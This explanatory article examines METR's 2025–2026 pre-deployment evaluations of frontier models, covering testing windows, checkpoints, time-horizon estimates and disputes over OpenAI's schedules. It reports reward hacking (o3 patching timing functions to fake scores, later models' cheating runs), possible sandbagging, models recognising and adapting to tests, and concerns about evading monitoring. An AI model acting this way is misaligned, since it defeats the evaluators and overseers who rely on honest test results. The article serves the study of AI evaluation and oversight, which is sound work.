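# Disputes over testing time and developer access in METR's 2025 evaluations

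## How METR tests a model before release

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. In early 2025 it tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3, before their public release, with limits on its time and on what it could see. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The dispute raises the practical question of how much an outside organisation can learn about a model in the days or weeks before launch.

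Testing a model before release is called pre-deployment evaluation, and an organisation outside the developer that does it is called a third-party evaluator. METR started inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent at the end of 2023. It lists evaluations from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR did most of these in partnership with the developer, but it examined models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement.

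METR accepts no payment for this work. It is funded mainly by donations, refuses any from employees of frontier AI companies, and in August 2026 announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Developers do give it access to models and what METR calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which companies meter the use of a model), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer can withhold access to a model, in which case METR has to wait until the release to test it.

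### From checkpoint to time horizon

One example is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, for which METR published a dated log. On 4 November 2025 OpenAI gave METR access to an early checkpoint, a saved version of a model that may differ from the one released. The next day METR could also see the model's reasoning traces, or chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. That day METR also sent OpenAI questions about how OpenAI had trained the model and was using it. Answers to such questions are called developer assurances. OpenAI supplied another checkpoint on the 7th, answered the most critical questions on the 10th, and confirmed on the 11th that the newer checkpoint was final. On the 12th METR learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary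 report on the 14th.

A language model alone only produces text, so METR gives it practical work through an agent scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. In the simplest scaffold described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a command and the scaffold runs it and returns the output, repeating until the model submits an answer or hits a usage limit. METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks to pick a scaffold and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. This is called elicitation, which means getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training. METR scores the model on a separate, larger set of tasks.

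Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR measures their length by the time a skilled person needs. Picking out the shell script among four file names takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful ones as a task's length. The people had about five years' experience on average but were new to the code, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a capable newcomer two hours. When METR gave some of its own software tasks to such contractors, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

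Each attempt by the model counts as a success or a failure, and METR then fits a curve of success against task length:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. The fit gives β, which is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, so the model succeeds half the time.

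The following table gives invented figures for one imaginary model under two conditions. In the right-hand column, a tight token limit cuts off half of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on the two longer tasks.

| Human time for the task | Success with an ample token limit | Success with a tight limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 18% |
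| 16 hours | 14% | 7% |
| **Time horizon from the fit** | **2 hours** | **about 1 hour 20 minutes** |

With logarithms to base 2, the middle column gives β = 0.6 and a curve that crosses 50% at two hours and 80% at about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This figure doesn't measure how long the model can run by itself, and it doesn't mean the model will succeed at every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed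 results on the rest.

A model's measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revision enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% though the model had not changed. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

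METR then judges the risk. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, it considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire resources, keep them and evade shutdown. It projected growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's models six months ahead, allowing for the possibility that the company had already been using a comparable model internally for 60 days. The 97.5th percentile of the results was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR adopted 20 hours as a conservative ceiling. It concluded that the risk was very low unless the trend broke. METR based this judgment on its experience that agents do worse in messy real settings than on tidy tasks, not on a formula connecting 20 hours to either danger.

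### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

A genuine success proves that a model can do a task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it on another attempt or in a different set-up. Scores of this kind therefore give only a lower bound on ability. An evaluator who saw only the right-hand column of the invented table would report 1 hour 20 minutes, and could not tell from that number that the same model could manage two hours. Calling a model safe because it is too weak to do serious harm requires an upper bound.

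OpenAI accepts the point in its *GPT-4.5 system card*, the report on safety tests that it published with the model. The company wrote that its evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", and that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds could reveal more capabilities. It repeated the passage in its *o3 and o4-mini system card*. Both cards also note, when describing METR's work, that testing a fully trained model lets third parties give only "limited safety assurances".

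The gap between the lower bound and the true value depends partly on testing time. METR makes six attempts at each task, or about a thousand in total for a full evaluation. These runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to review suspicious runs. The testing window is the time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the date its results are due. If the window is shorter than one to two weeks, the evaluator has to cut something, most likely elicitation or checking. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 lists METR's access as seven days.

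The model version matters because a checkpoint's score applies to the released model only if the two perform alike. The bug notice of 12 November put that in doubt late in the work. To check elicitation, METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried two other scaffolds, which seemed to do worse than its own. Checks like these rule out some ways the true figure could be much higher, but they don't establish an upper bound.

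A test can also understate a model's abilities in ways that evaluators can't see without inside information. The model might underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging, or its developer might know of a technique that greatly improves its results. OpenAI told METR that it had shared any such technique, had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It searched 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, partly with an automated monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, and found no sign of sandbagging. METR called this evidence weak and said it had no great way to rule out sandbagging.

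Scores can also be too high because of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR's reviewers confirmed 14 cases in 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs and marked them as failures. If they had kept the original scores, the horizon would have been about 3 hours 50 minutes. By mid-2026, the way cheating was counted could largely determine the estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with the cheating runs discarded, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

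The suite was also running out of hard tasks. METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and it had timed people on only five of the enlarged suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. To judge GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which made its assessment more dependent on what the developer chose to disclose.

### Harm before release

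METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, posted in January 2025, the month before GPT-4.5 came out, argues that even a perfect measurement just before launch would come too late for some dangers. Crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices make sense because the main risk is to the customer and begins when the product goes on sale, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

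A model can cause harm before release if someone steals its weights, the numbers that make it work, and uses it without the developer's safeguards. METR pointed out that a company can end misuse by customers by taking a model offline, and can stop its own staff from using it, but the risk of theft exists as soon as the weights do. Employees might also misuse a model in secret, and a test that follows months of internal use does nothing to prevent that. The model itself might pursue goals nobody intended, by sabotaging research or copying itself off the company's machines, perhaps even during training. METR's position on this last danger has hardened with experience. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR wrote that developers need to make sure models are not simply learning to evade monitoring, and that this is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" because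 it requires deep access to internal systems.

METR made three recommendations to developers in January 2025. The first was to test earlier and forecast better. At a minimum, developers should check for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and they should avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. The second was to secure model weights before developing more powerful models, and to monitor how staff and AI agents use the models internally. The third was to disclose more, including how they decide whether to scale up and what dangerous abilities they find, with much stronger protection for whistleblowers so that outsiders can trust these disclosures.

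METR asked for more emphasis on these policies "instead of more pre-deployment testing", but its footnotes add that testing before release is likely necessary though insufficient, that developers should not stop doing it, and that the other measures are "much more neglected in comparison". The request suggests that METR's caveats about GPT-4.5 and o3 were not simply requests for longer testing windows. More days would have tightened the lower bound on what those models could do, but the models would have been just as exposed to theft or internal misuse in the meantime. The caveat in OpenAI's two system cards supports this reading, since it suggests testing models during development, testing them for sandbagging and accounting for known gaps in elicitation. Extra days before launch would help with the elicitation gaps and perhaps with sandbagging, but testing during development requires the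 developer to give evaluators access much sooner.

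## How long the evaluators had

### Seven days for GPT-4.5 and fifteen for o3

METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 before OpenAI released the model on 27 February 2025. According to the system card, OpenAI also shared some of its internal test results and helped METR interpret them. METR ran "quick experiments" on its autonomy and AI research tasks, using an agent scaffold with settings that suited o1, an earlier OpenAI model. METR estimated GPT-4.5's time horizon at around 30 minutes. The model performed between GPT-4o and o1, in line with the benchmark figures OpenAI had supplied.

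That agreement strengthened METR's findings, and METR told OpenAI that checking developers' internal results was a promising direction for outside evaluators. But if OpenAI and METR both failed to draw out some ability, their numbers would match and both would be too low. The stakes were fairly modest. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" and reported that it did worse than o1 on most tests of dangerous abilities, so METR could rely on what people already knew about a stronger model.

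OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025. It wrote in their system card that METR had found abilities beyond those of other public models and beyond METR's own projections. The work "spanned 15 days", and METR again had earlier checkpoints and a subset of OpenAI's internal results. Counting successful reward hacks as failures, METR estimated time horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. METR had updated its task suite since estimating 30 minutes for GPT-4.5, and OpenAI warned against comparing the new results directly with METR's previous work.

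According to OpenAI, METR didn't think the results meant that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, though it thought they underlined the need for more robust and comprehensive evaluations. OpenAI labels this passage as its own summary of METR's report, so OpenAI chose the wording, what to stress and what to leave out.

METR had roughly twice as long with o3 as with GPT-4.5, but the system cards for both models carry the same caveat that tests of a fully trained model can provide only limited assurance. More time at the end of training doesn't remove that limit. METR said this more bluntly that August, in a passage OpenAI included in the GPT-5 system card. It wrote that if it had found significant risks, the best time to act on them would have passed before it received access.

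### Days of access and days of work

The seven days for GPT-4.5 were days of access to a model, while the 15 days for o3 were the span of METR's work. The work can be shorter than the access period if evaluators lose time to weekends and broken infrastructure, or longer if they keep reading transcripts after access ends.

METR's figure for o3 was longer. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, quotes METR's report as describing work "conducted over only three weeks". The two figures may not conflict, since 15 working days make three weeks. Or OpenAI may have counted only the time METR spent testing, while METR also counted the analysis. If OpenAI meant calendar days, METR had ten or eleven working days, about a third fewer than in three full weeks. The word "only" suggests that METR considered the time short.

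Testing time can also be measured in hours of labor. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts. That averages about twelve hours each, although the campaigns covered a much longer period. The length of a testing period therefore doesn't determine how long each tester spent on a model or how much work the testers did in total.

### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

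The best-known criticism of OpenAI's schedule appeared in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) on 11 April, five days before o3's release. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

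The reported cause was OpenAI's effort to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to the sources in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes a person who was testing o3, who said of the technology, "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster", and called this reckless. The newspaper's sources had separate complaints about OpenAI's use of checkpoints and a lack of fine-tuning tests.

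The complaint about time is persuasive largely because testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, as Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relays. At that pace, neither a seven-day nor a 15-day window would have been enough to find them. But METR may have been able to work faster in 2025, because it could start with a prepared suite of tasks and years of experience, whereas in 2022 OpenAI was asking outside experts to probe GPT-4 qualitatively. Prepared tests speed up the search for anticipated abilities but help less with finding unexpected ones.

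OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Outsource Accelerator quotes Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, as saying the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". When a reporter asked about the story the following week, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking and limiting severe risks from its models. The spokesperson called OpenAI's safety practices rigorous and suggested that talk of reduced testing was unfair.

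The framework does little to answer a complaint about time. OpenAI published the update on 15 April, four days after the story, and o3 was the first launch under it. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) describes changes to which risks OpenAI tests for and when it would release a risky model, but it doesn't describe a minimum testing period. One change supports the worry about competition, because OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Some safety experts still welcomed the update for its clearer risk categories and its attention to dangers such as autonomous replication.

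### How far automation can shorten the work

The claim about automation has better support. OpenAI ran automated tests for dangerous abilities throughout GPT-4.5's training, on early checkpoints, and again on the launched model. A developer that works this way knows a good deal about a model before the final days of testing, so counting only those days understates how much testing it did. Outside evaluators lack this knowledge unless the developer gives them early access or shares its results.

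Automation also replaced some human work. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI chose not to organize a new round of human red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful output. It reused difficult prompts from red teaming of recent models, reasoning that they were still hard enough to be informative. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe output on only 51% of one set and 46% of another. But people had written the first set to defeat o3-mini, an older model, so it could not reveal a new weakness in GPT-4.5 that nobody had thought to look for.

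METR's experience suggests a limit to how much time automation can save, since repairs and review take up most of a full evaluation. Some of the review can also be automated. For GPT-5, METR had a monitor built on o4-mini read 789 runs, and the monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging. When people read the reasoning traces, they noticed that the model sometimes recognized it was being tested and even changed its approach to suit the kind of test. Reviewers need time to find out whether such behavior affected the scores.

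OpenAI's reply is plausible for repeated tests of familiar dangers, where automation can do in hours what once took people weeks. It is less convincing for qualitative probing, which reportedly took two months to produce results with GPT-4. Heidecke's "good balance" is a judgment about how much of that slower work a company can give up, and OpenAI offered no figures that would let outsiders check it.

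### Months before 2025, and after

GPT-4 is a reasonable example of a long testing period. According to miclchen, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the model's launch. That fits the six months the newspaper reported, but OpenAI didn't say how long any one expert had access.

The drop from months to days began before 2025. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) also covered the story. According to The Decoder, a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, conceded that the schedule was compressed but said the team had done the tests. External red teamers, however, had access to versions of the model from early March, about two and a half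 months before launch. Both "a week" and "more than two months" could therefore accurately describe GPT-4o's testing, depending on which testers were meant.

The claim about o3 is ambiguous in the same way. The newspaper's anonymous sources included people with knowledge of internal testing as well as outside groups. OpenAI's card for o3 mentions five outside organizations that tested the models: METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and government institutes in the United States and Britain. It gives a duration only for METR. It could therefore be true both that METR had 15 days and that some other testers had less than a week.

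METR's testing windows at OpenAI grew during this period, from six days with o1-preview in September 2024 to seven with GPT-4.5, 15 with o3 and three weeks with GPT-5. The newspaper's comparison between 2023 and 2025 may still be right about the general direction, but METR's shortest window came before the story was published.

METR also had a short window to test Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in the same month as GPT-4.5. It did most of its reported work on the model in a single week. Competitive pressure on every developer's schedule could explain these short windows, but so could developers simply finishing their models late and setting launch dates early. The windows alone therefore can't confirm the motive that the newspaper's sources gave.

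### Windows from 2024 to 2026

miclchen compiled the published windows with the help of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected the results, and advises readers who need verified information to go to the originals. The developers' system cards confirm the entries for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the 15 days for o3, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. In the table below, working days are weekdays, with no allowance for public holidays.

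| Model and release | Evaluator | Reported window | Working days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work in one week | About 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access | About 5 | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 10 to 15 | OpenAI; miclchen |
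| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work | About 15 | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | miclchen |
| *EU Code of Practice, July 2025* | *Benchmark* | *At least 20 business days* | *20* | miclchen |

The last row comes from the EU's code for general-purpose AI, a voluntary means of complying with the AI Act. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. It was published after o3's release in April 2025, so OpenAI could not have been following it then. By that measure, METR had about a quarter of the recommended time for GPT-4.5 and between half and three-quarters of it for o3. METR came closest to the recommended time with GPT-5, receiving its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release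 on 7 August. But it delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and it's unclear whether its access continued after that.

The table doesn't show a steady trend, partly because the evaluators had different jobs. SecureBio ran its own biology tests on GPT-5.5, while METR tried to judge how well models work on their own. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research. In three working days it found no sabotage on its suite of tasks, but it warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the model might behave differently when it recognized a test.

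Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reached no conclusion about the same model. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on the 26th, ahead of a launch on 5 February. In preliminary tests the model often remarked that it was under evaluation, so Apollo decided it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken significant time to develop, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. The contrast with the British institute fits the pattern with automation. A few days can be enough to run an existing suite, but if the model's behavior undermines the suite, the evaluator has to develop new tests.

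A developer also needs time between an evaluator's results and the release to act on what the evaluator finds. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before launch and gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before launch. SecureBio's testing period ended two weeks before OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out. For GPT-5, two other groups spent two weeks looking for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable, and OpenAI made some fixes before release. A developer can change safeguards of that kind within days, but OpenAI would have found it much harder to act within a week on a finding that the model itself was too dangerous.

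By late 2026 METR's access periods at Anthropic had settled at ten business days, half the EU benchmark. METR (2026) reported that length for Claude Mythos 5.1, and METR (2026) reported the same for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. But METR was relying less on its own tests. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, along with what METR knew about trends and earlier models. Its own experiments complemented this information. This was a much larger version of the arrangement for GPT-4.5, when OpenAI's internal results supplemented a week of quick experiments.

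METR has also begun to do some of this work independently of model launch dates. It recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, almost seven weeks before publishing them (METR, 2026). For its broader view of how far AI is automating research at Anthropic, METR refers readers to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on much more internal information than the ten-day evaluations did.

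## Which version was tested, and how hard it was pushed

Outside evaluators get more time if they start before a model is finished, but then they test a different version from the one released. How much this matters depends on how much training remains. METR (2024) measured an extreme case by running versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or building a small web service. The raw model, trained only to predict text, succeeded 5% of the time. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded 30% of the time. METR got a comparable gain by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

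METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so better prompting would probably narrow the gap. The checkpoints METR tested in 2025 were also much closer to release, judging by the caveat in both system cards, which covers fully trained models. A few more weeks of training would normally add far less than 25 percentage points.

Late training can also change how a model behaves without making it more capable. METR detected o3 trying to reward hack in roughly 1% of all task attempts. In one task, to speed up a graphics-chip operation, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by patching the timing functions to record an implausibly short time. Further training could make this behavior rarer or teach the model to hide it, and METR's rate would then no longer describe the o3 that customers used. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government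 institutes, similarly warned that their joint evaluation of o1 was a partial assessment "at a particular point in time".

### The dispute over checkpoints

In the Financial Times report of April 2025, a former technical employee of OpenAI criticized the company's use of checkpoints. According to The Decoder, this person called it bad practice to test versions that the company then keeps developing. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

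OpenAI's checkpoints may have matched its releases every time so far, but the testing procedure would still be poor if outsiders had no way to notice the first exception. OpenAI can check for differences because it ran automated tests on GPT-4.5 both during training and after launch. Comparing the two sets of scores would provide the most direct support for its claim that the versions match. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4.5 system card that figures for the model in production "may vary slightly" with system updates, final parameters and other factors.

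It isn't clear which assessors had which version of o3. OpenAI wrote in the card that third-party assessors received early checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini as well as the final launch candidates, but in the passage on METR it wrote only that METR "evaluated earlier checkpoints". METR may never have received the launch candidates, or may have received them too late in its 15 days to use them. OpenAI may also have been describing the assessors as a group, not each one. In any of these cases, METR's estimate of an hour and a half was for an unfinished version of o3.

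OpenAI's own image tests for o3 had a related problem. Red teamers received several near-final checkpoints during the exercise, and OpenAI pooled the results. The pooled scores don't show whether a weakness had disappeared by the last checkpoint or first appeared in it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers incremental updates to a model if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". That seems a sensible way to avoid repeating every test after every small change. But someone has to test the updated model to know whether the increase is significant, and an evaluator whose access ended with the earlier checkpoint can't.

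### How ten days became two

METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, shows what late changes do to a schedule.

| Date in November | Event | Days left until the preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | METR receives an early checkpoint | 10 |
| 7 | METR receives a second checkpoint | 7 |
| 11 | OpenAI says the second checkpoint is final | 3 |
| 12 | OpenAI reports a possible bug and advises rerunning the tests | 2 |
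| 14 | METR sends OpenAI its preliminary report | 0 |

METR says the evaluation took place over two weeks. But it collected the results in its published report after the notice of the 12th, except those it explicitly links to an early checkpoint. Any final results in the preliminary report therefore came from about two days of work. METR may have continued testing after the 14th, and its log has no entry for when OpenAI fixed the bug, if there was one.

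Two days is enough to run the tests but leaves little time to review the results. METR saved time by having a monitor based on GPT-5 screen the runs for reward hacking, so people only had to examine the 27 it flagged. The monitor had caught 95% of known cases from other models, so it probably missed few. However, a new model might cheat in ways those cases didn't include.

The earlier days of work were still useful. METR had read through failed runs by an earlier checkpoint to find broken tasks, which would be broken for any model. It had also given an early checkpoint three tries at each of two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that recommends when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game. It then gave the later version two tries at each. All ten attempts failed, though one at the stargazing program got noticeably further than GPT-5 had.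 The two versions performed similarly, as they would if OpenAI's claim about checkpoints were true, but tasks that neither can do are a poor way to tell models apart.

METR had another protection against small differences between versions. After testing GPT-5, it judged that further development would stay low-risk as long as the improvement was no bigger than the step from o3 to GPT-5 and OpenAI made no risky changes to the model's design or to what it could access. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only had to fall within that margin, and a few days of extra training would use little of it. The margin protects less against a change in the model's honesty, which METR's measure of task length wouldn't detect.

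### What elicitation adds

METR's six days with o1-preview in September 2024 show how much the scaffold can matter. METR said that month that four days of work on the scaffold had raised the model's performance from well below GPT-4o's to that of the best public model. Without that work, METR would have reported that OpenAI's new reasoning model was weaker than its older one. In its summary, METR reported that neither o1-preview nor the smaller o1-mini exceeded the best public model it had evaluated, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

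In its earlier experiments with GPT-4, by contrast, METR added better tools, revised the prompts and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose only from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Yet two openly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

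These results may differ because improving a scaffold helps most when the existing one suits the model poorly. METR's scaffolds already suited GPT-4, so more work on them added little, whereas o1-preview was a new kind of model that reasoned at length before answering. GPT-4.5 may have had the opposite problem, because it was not a reasoning model but METR ran it in a scaffold optimized for o1. OpenAI's card has no METR result for GPT-4.5 in a scaffold designed for it, so we don't know how much the mismatch lowered its performance, if at all. METR's results roughly matched OpenAI's internal benchmark figures, so they are unlikely to understate GPT-4.5's ability as much as the first scores understated o1-preview's.

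For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published enough to show how its estimate moves with the choices behind it.

| Condition | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Seven flawed tasks dropped | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Reward hacks counted as successes | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both of these changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold in place of METR's | Under 1 hour |

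The lowest figure came from Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. METR ran it on a slightly different set of tasks, so the comparison isn't exact. METR also suspects OpenAI designed Codex for other ways of working. An evaluator with time to try only Codex would have reported less than half of METR's main estimate.

Dropping the flawed tasks probably makes the estimate more accurate, since these tasks were ambiguous or required tools the agent lacked. But METR checked only failed runs for flaws, so the correction could only raise the score. It also raised GPT-5's horizon by about the same 28%, which left the comparison between the two models unchanged.

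Counting reward hacks as successes is harder to defend. It also makes the estimate much less certain, raising the upper end of the confidence interval from about 6 hours to 10. With both changes, the upper end reaches 17.4 hours.

METR wrote that even five and a quarter hours "still seems far from concerning", but a rough calculation suggests that its margin was thinner than this sounds. METR's worst-case projection was 13 hours 25 minutes, against its ceiling of 20 hours. If the projection rose in proportion to the estimate, dropping the flawed tasks would take it to about 17 hours, counting reward hacks as successes to about 19, and doing both to about 26. The ceiling was a guess at how far ability might grow, not a threshold of danger, so exceeding it wouldn't by itself mean that the model was unsafe. But METR would have had to defend its conclusion at a level of ability it hadn't considered.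 It avoids that problem if it treats cheating as failure, which it had good reason to do.

### The dispute over fine-tuning

Unlike prompts and scaffolds, fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on selected examples. It can bring out abilities that prompts and scaffolds miss, and it can also stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned models for misuse such as developing biological weapons, but had done so only with older, less capable models. Such tests are expensive because they require special datasets, training runs and outside experts. The Decoder adds that in its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned only that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, and gave no such results for newer models.

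OpenAI replied that there is no agreed standard for fine-tuning tests, and that it follows best practice and discloses its methods. This doesn't contradict the newspaper. The lack of a standard explains why companies test differently, but not why OpenAI would fine-tune an older model and leave out a stronger one.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues for such tests in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He praised OpenAI as the only company that had committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task, but found limited evidence that it was doing so. One commenter, who helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled warning then that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. Colleagues agreed and said they would get to it eventually. Another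 commenter pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't yet exist on release day, because users keep building better scaffolds. Fine-tuning would therefore raise the lower bound on what a model can do, but wouldn't establish an upper bound.

OpenAI changed the commitment days after the newspaper's story. Under the updated framework, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and the best available scaffolds, to try to match what a plausible attacker could get out of a model. The framework mentions fine-tuning as a step for models whose weights OpenAI will release. Adler was happy overall to see an update, but he objected that the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and called this "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Goldman and Kahn reported.

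The new rule makes some sense, because people can't retrain a model they can only chat with, as they could if its weights were public. OpenAI also lists opening fine-tuning to customers as a change that can bring an existing model back under the framework. The rule works less well for theft, because a thief could fine-tune weights that OpenAI never meant to release.

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested a version trained to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The biology training used tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing. The cybersecurity training used capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the solver must find a hidden string. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3.

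METR (2025) reviewed the method after OpenAI had tried it on o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. Several of the 17 concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten experts. METR asked OpenAI to fine-tune on material more like the test, and OpenAI added protocols in which o3 had inserted mistakes. METR also asked OpenAI to distinguish failures caused by refusal from those caused by inability.

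OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. Even so, OpenAI wrote down a method and outsiders improved it on a short schedule, which weakens the argument that there is no agreed method.

### Earlier tests and a margin for error

The former employee's objection to testing unfinished checkpoints need not conflict with METR's request for earlier testing. A test in the middle of training can reveal dangers that already exist inside the company, while a test of the finished version can reveal what customers will get. A checkpoint from the last weeks before launch serves neither purpose well, because it arrives late for the first and may differ from the product.

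In its framework, OpenAI commits to selecting a checkpoint during development if its forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk before release. This partly meets METR's request, but it relies on forecasts, which can be too low. For example, o3 exceeded METR's own projections.

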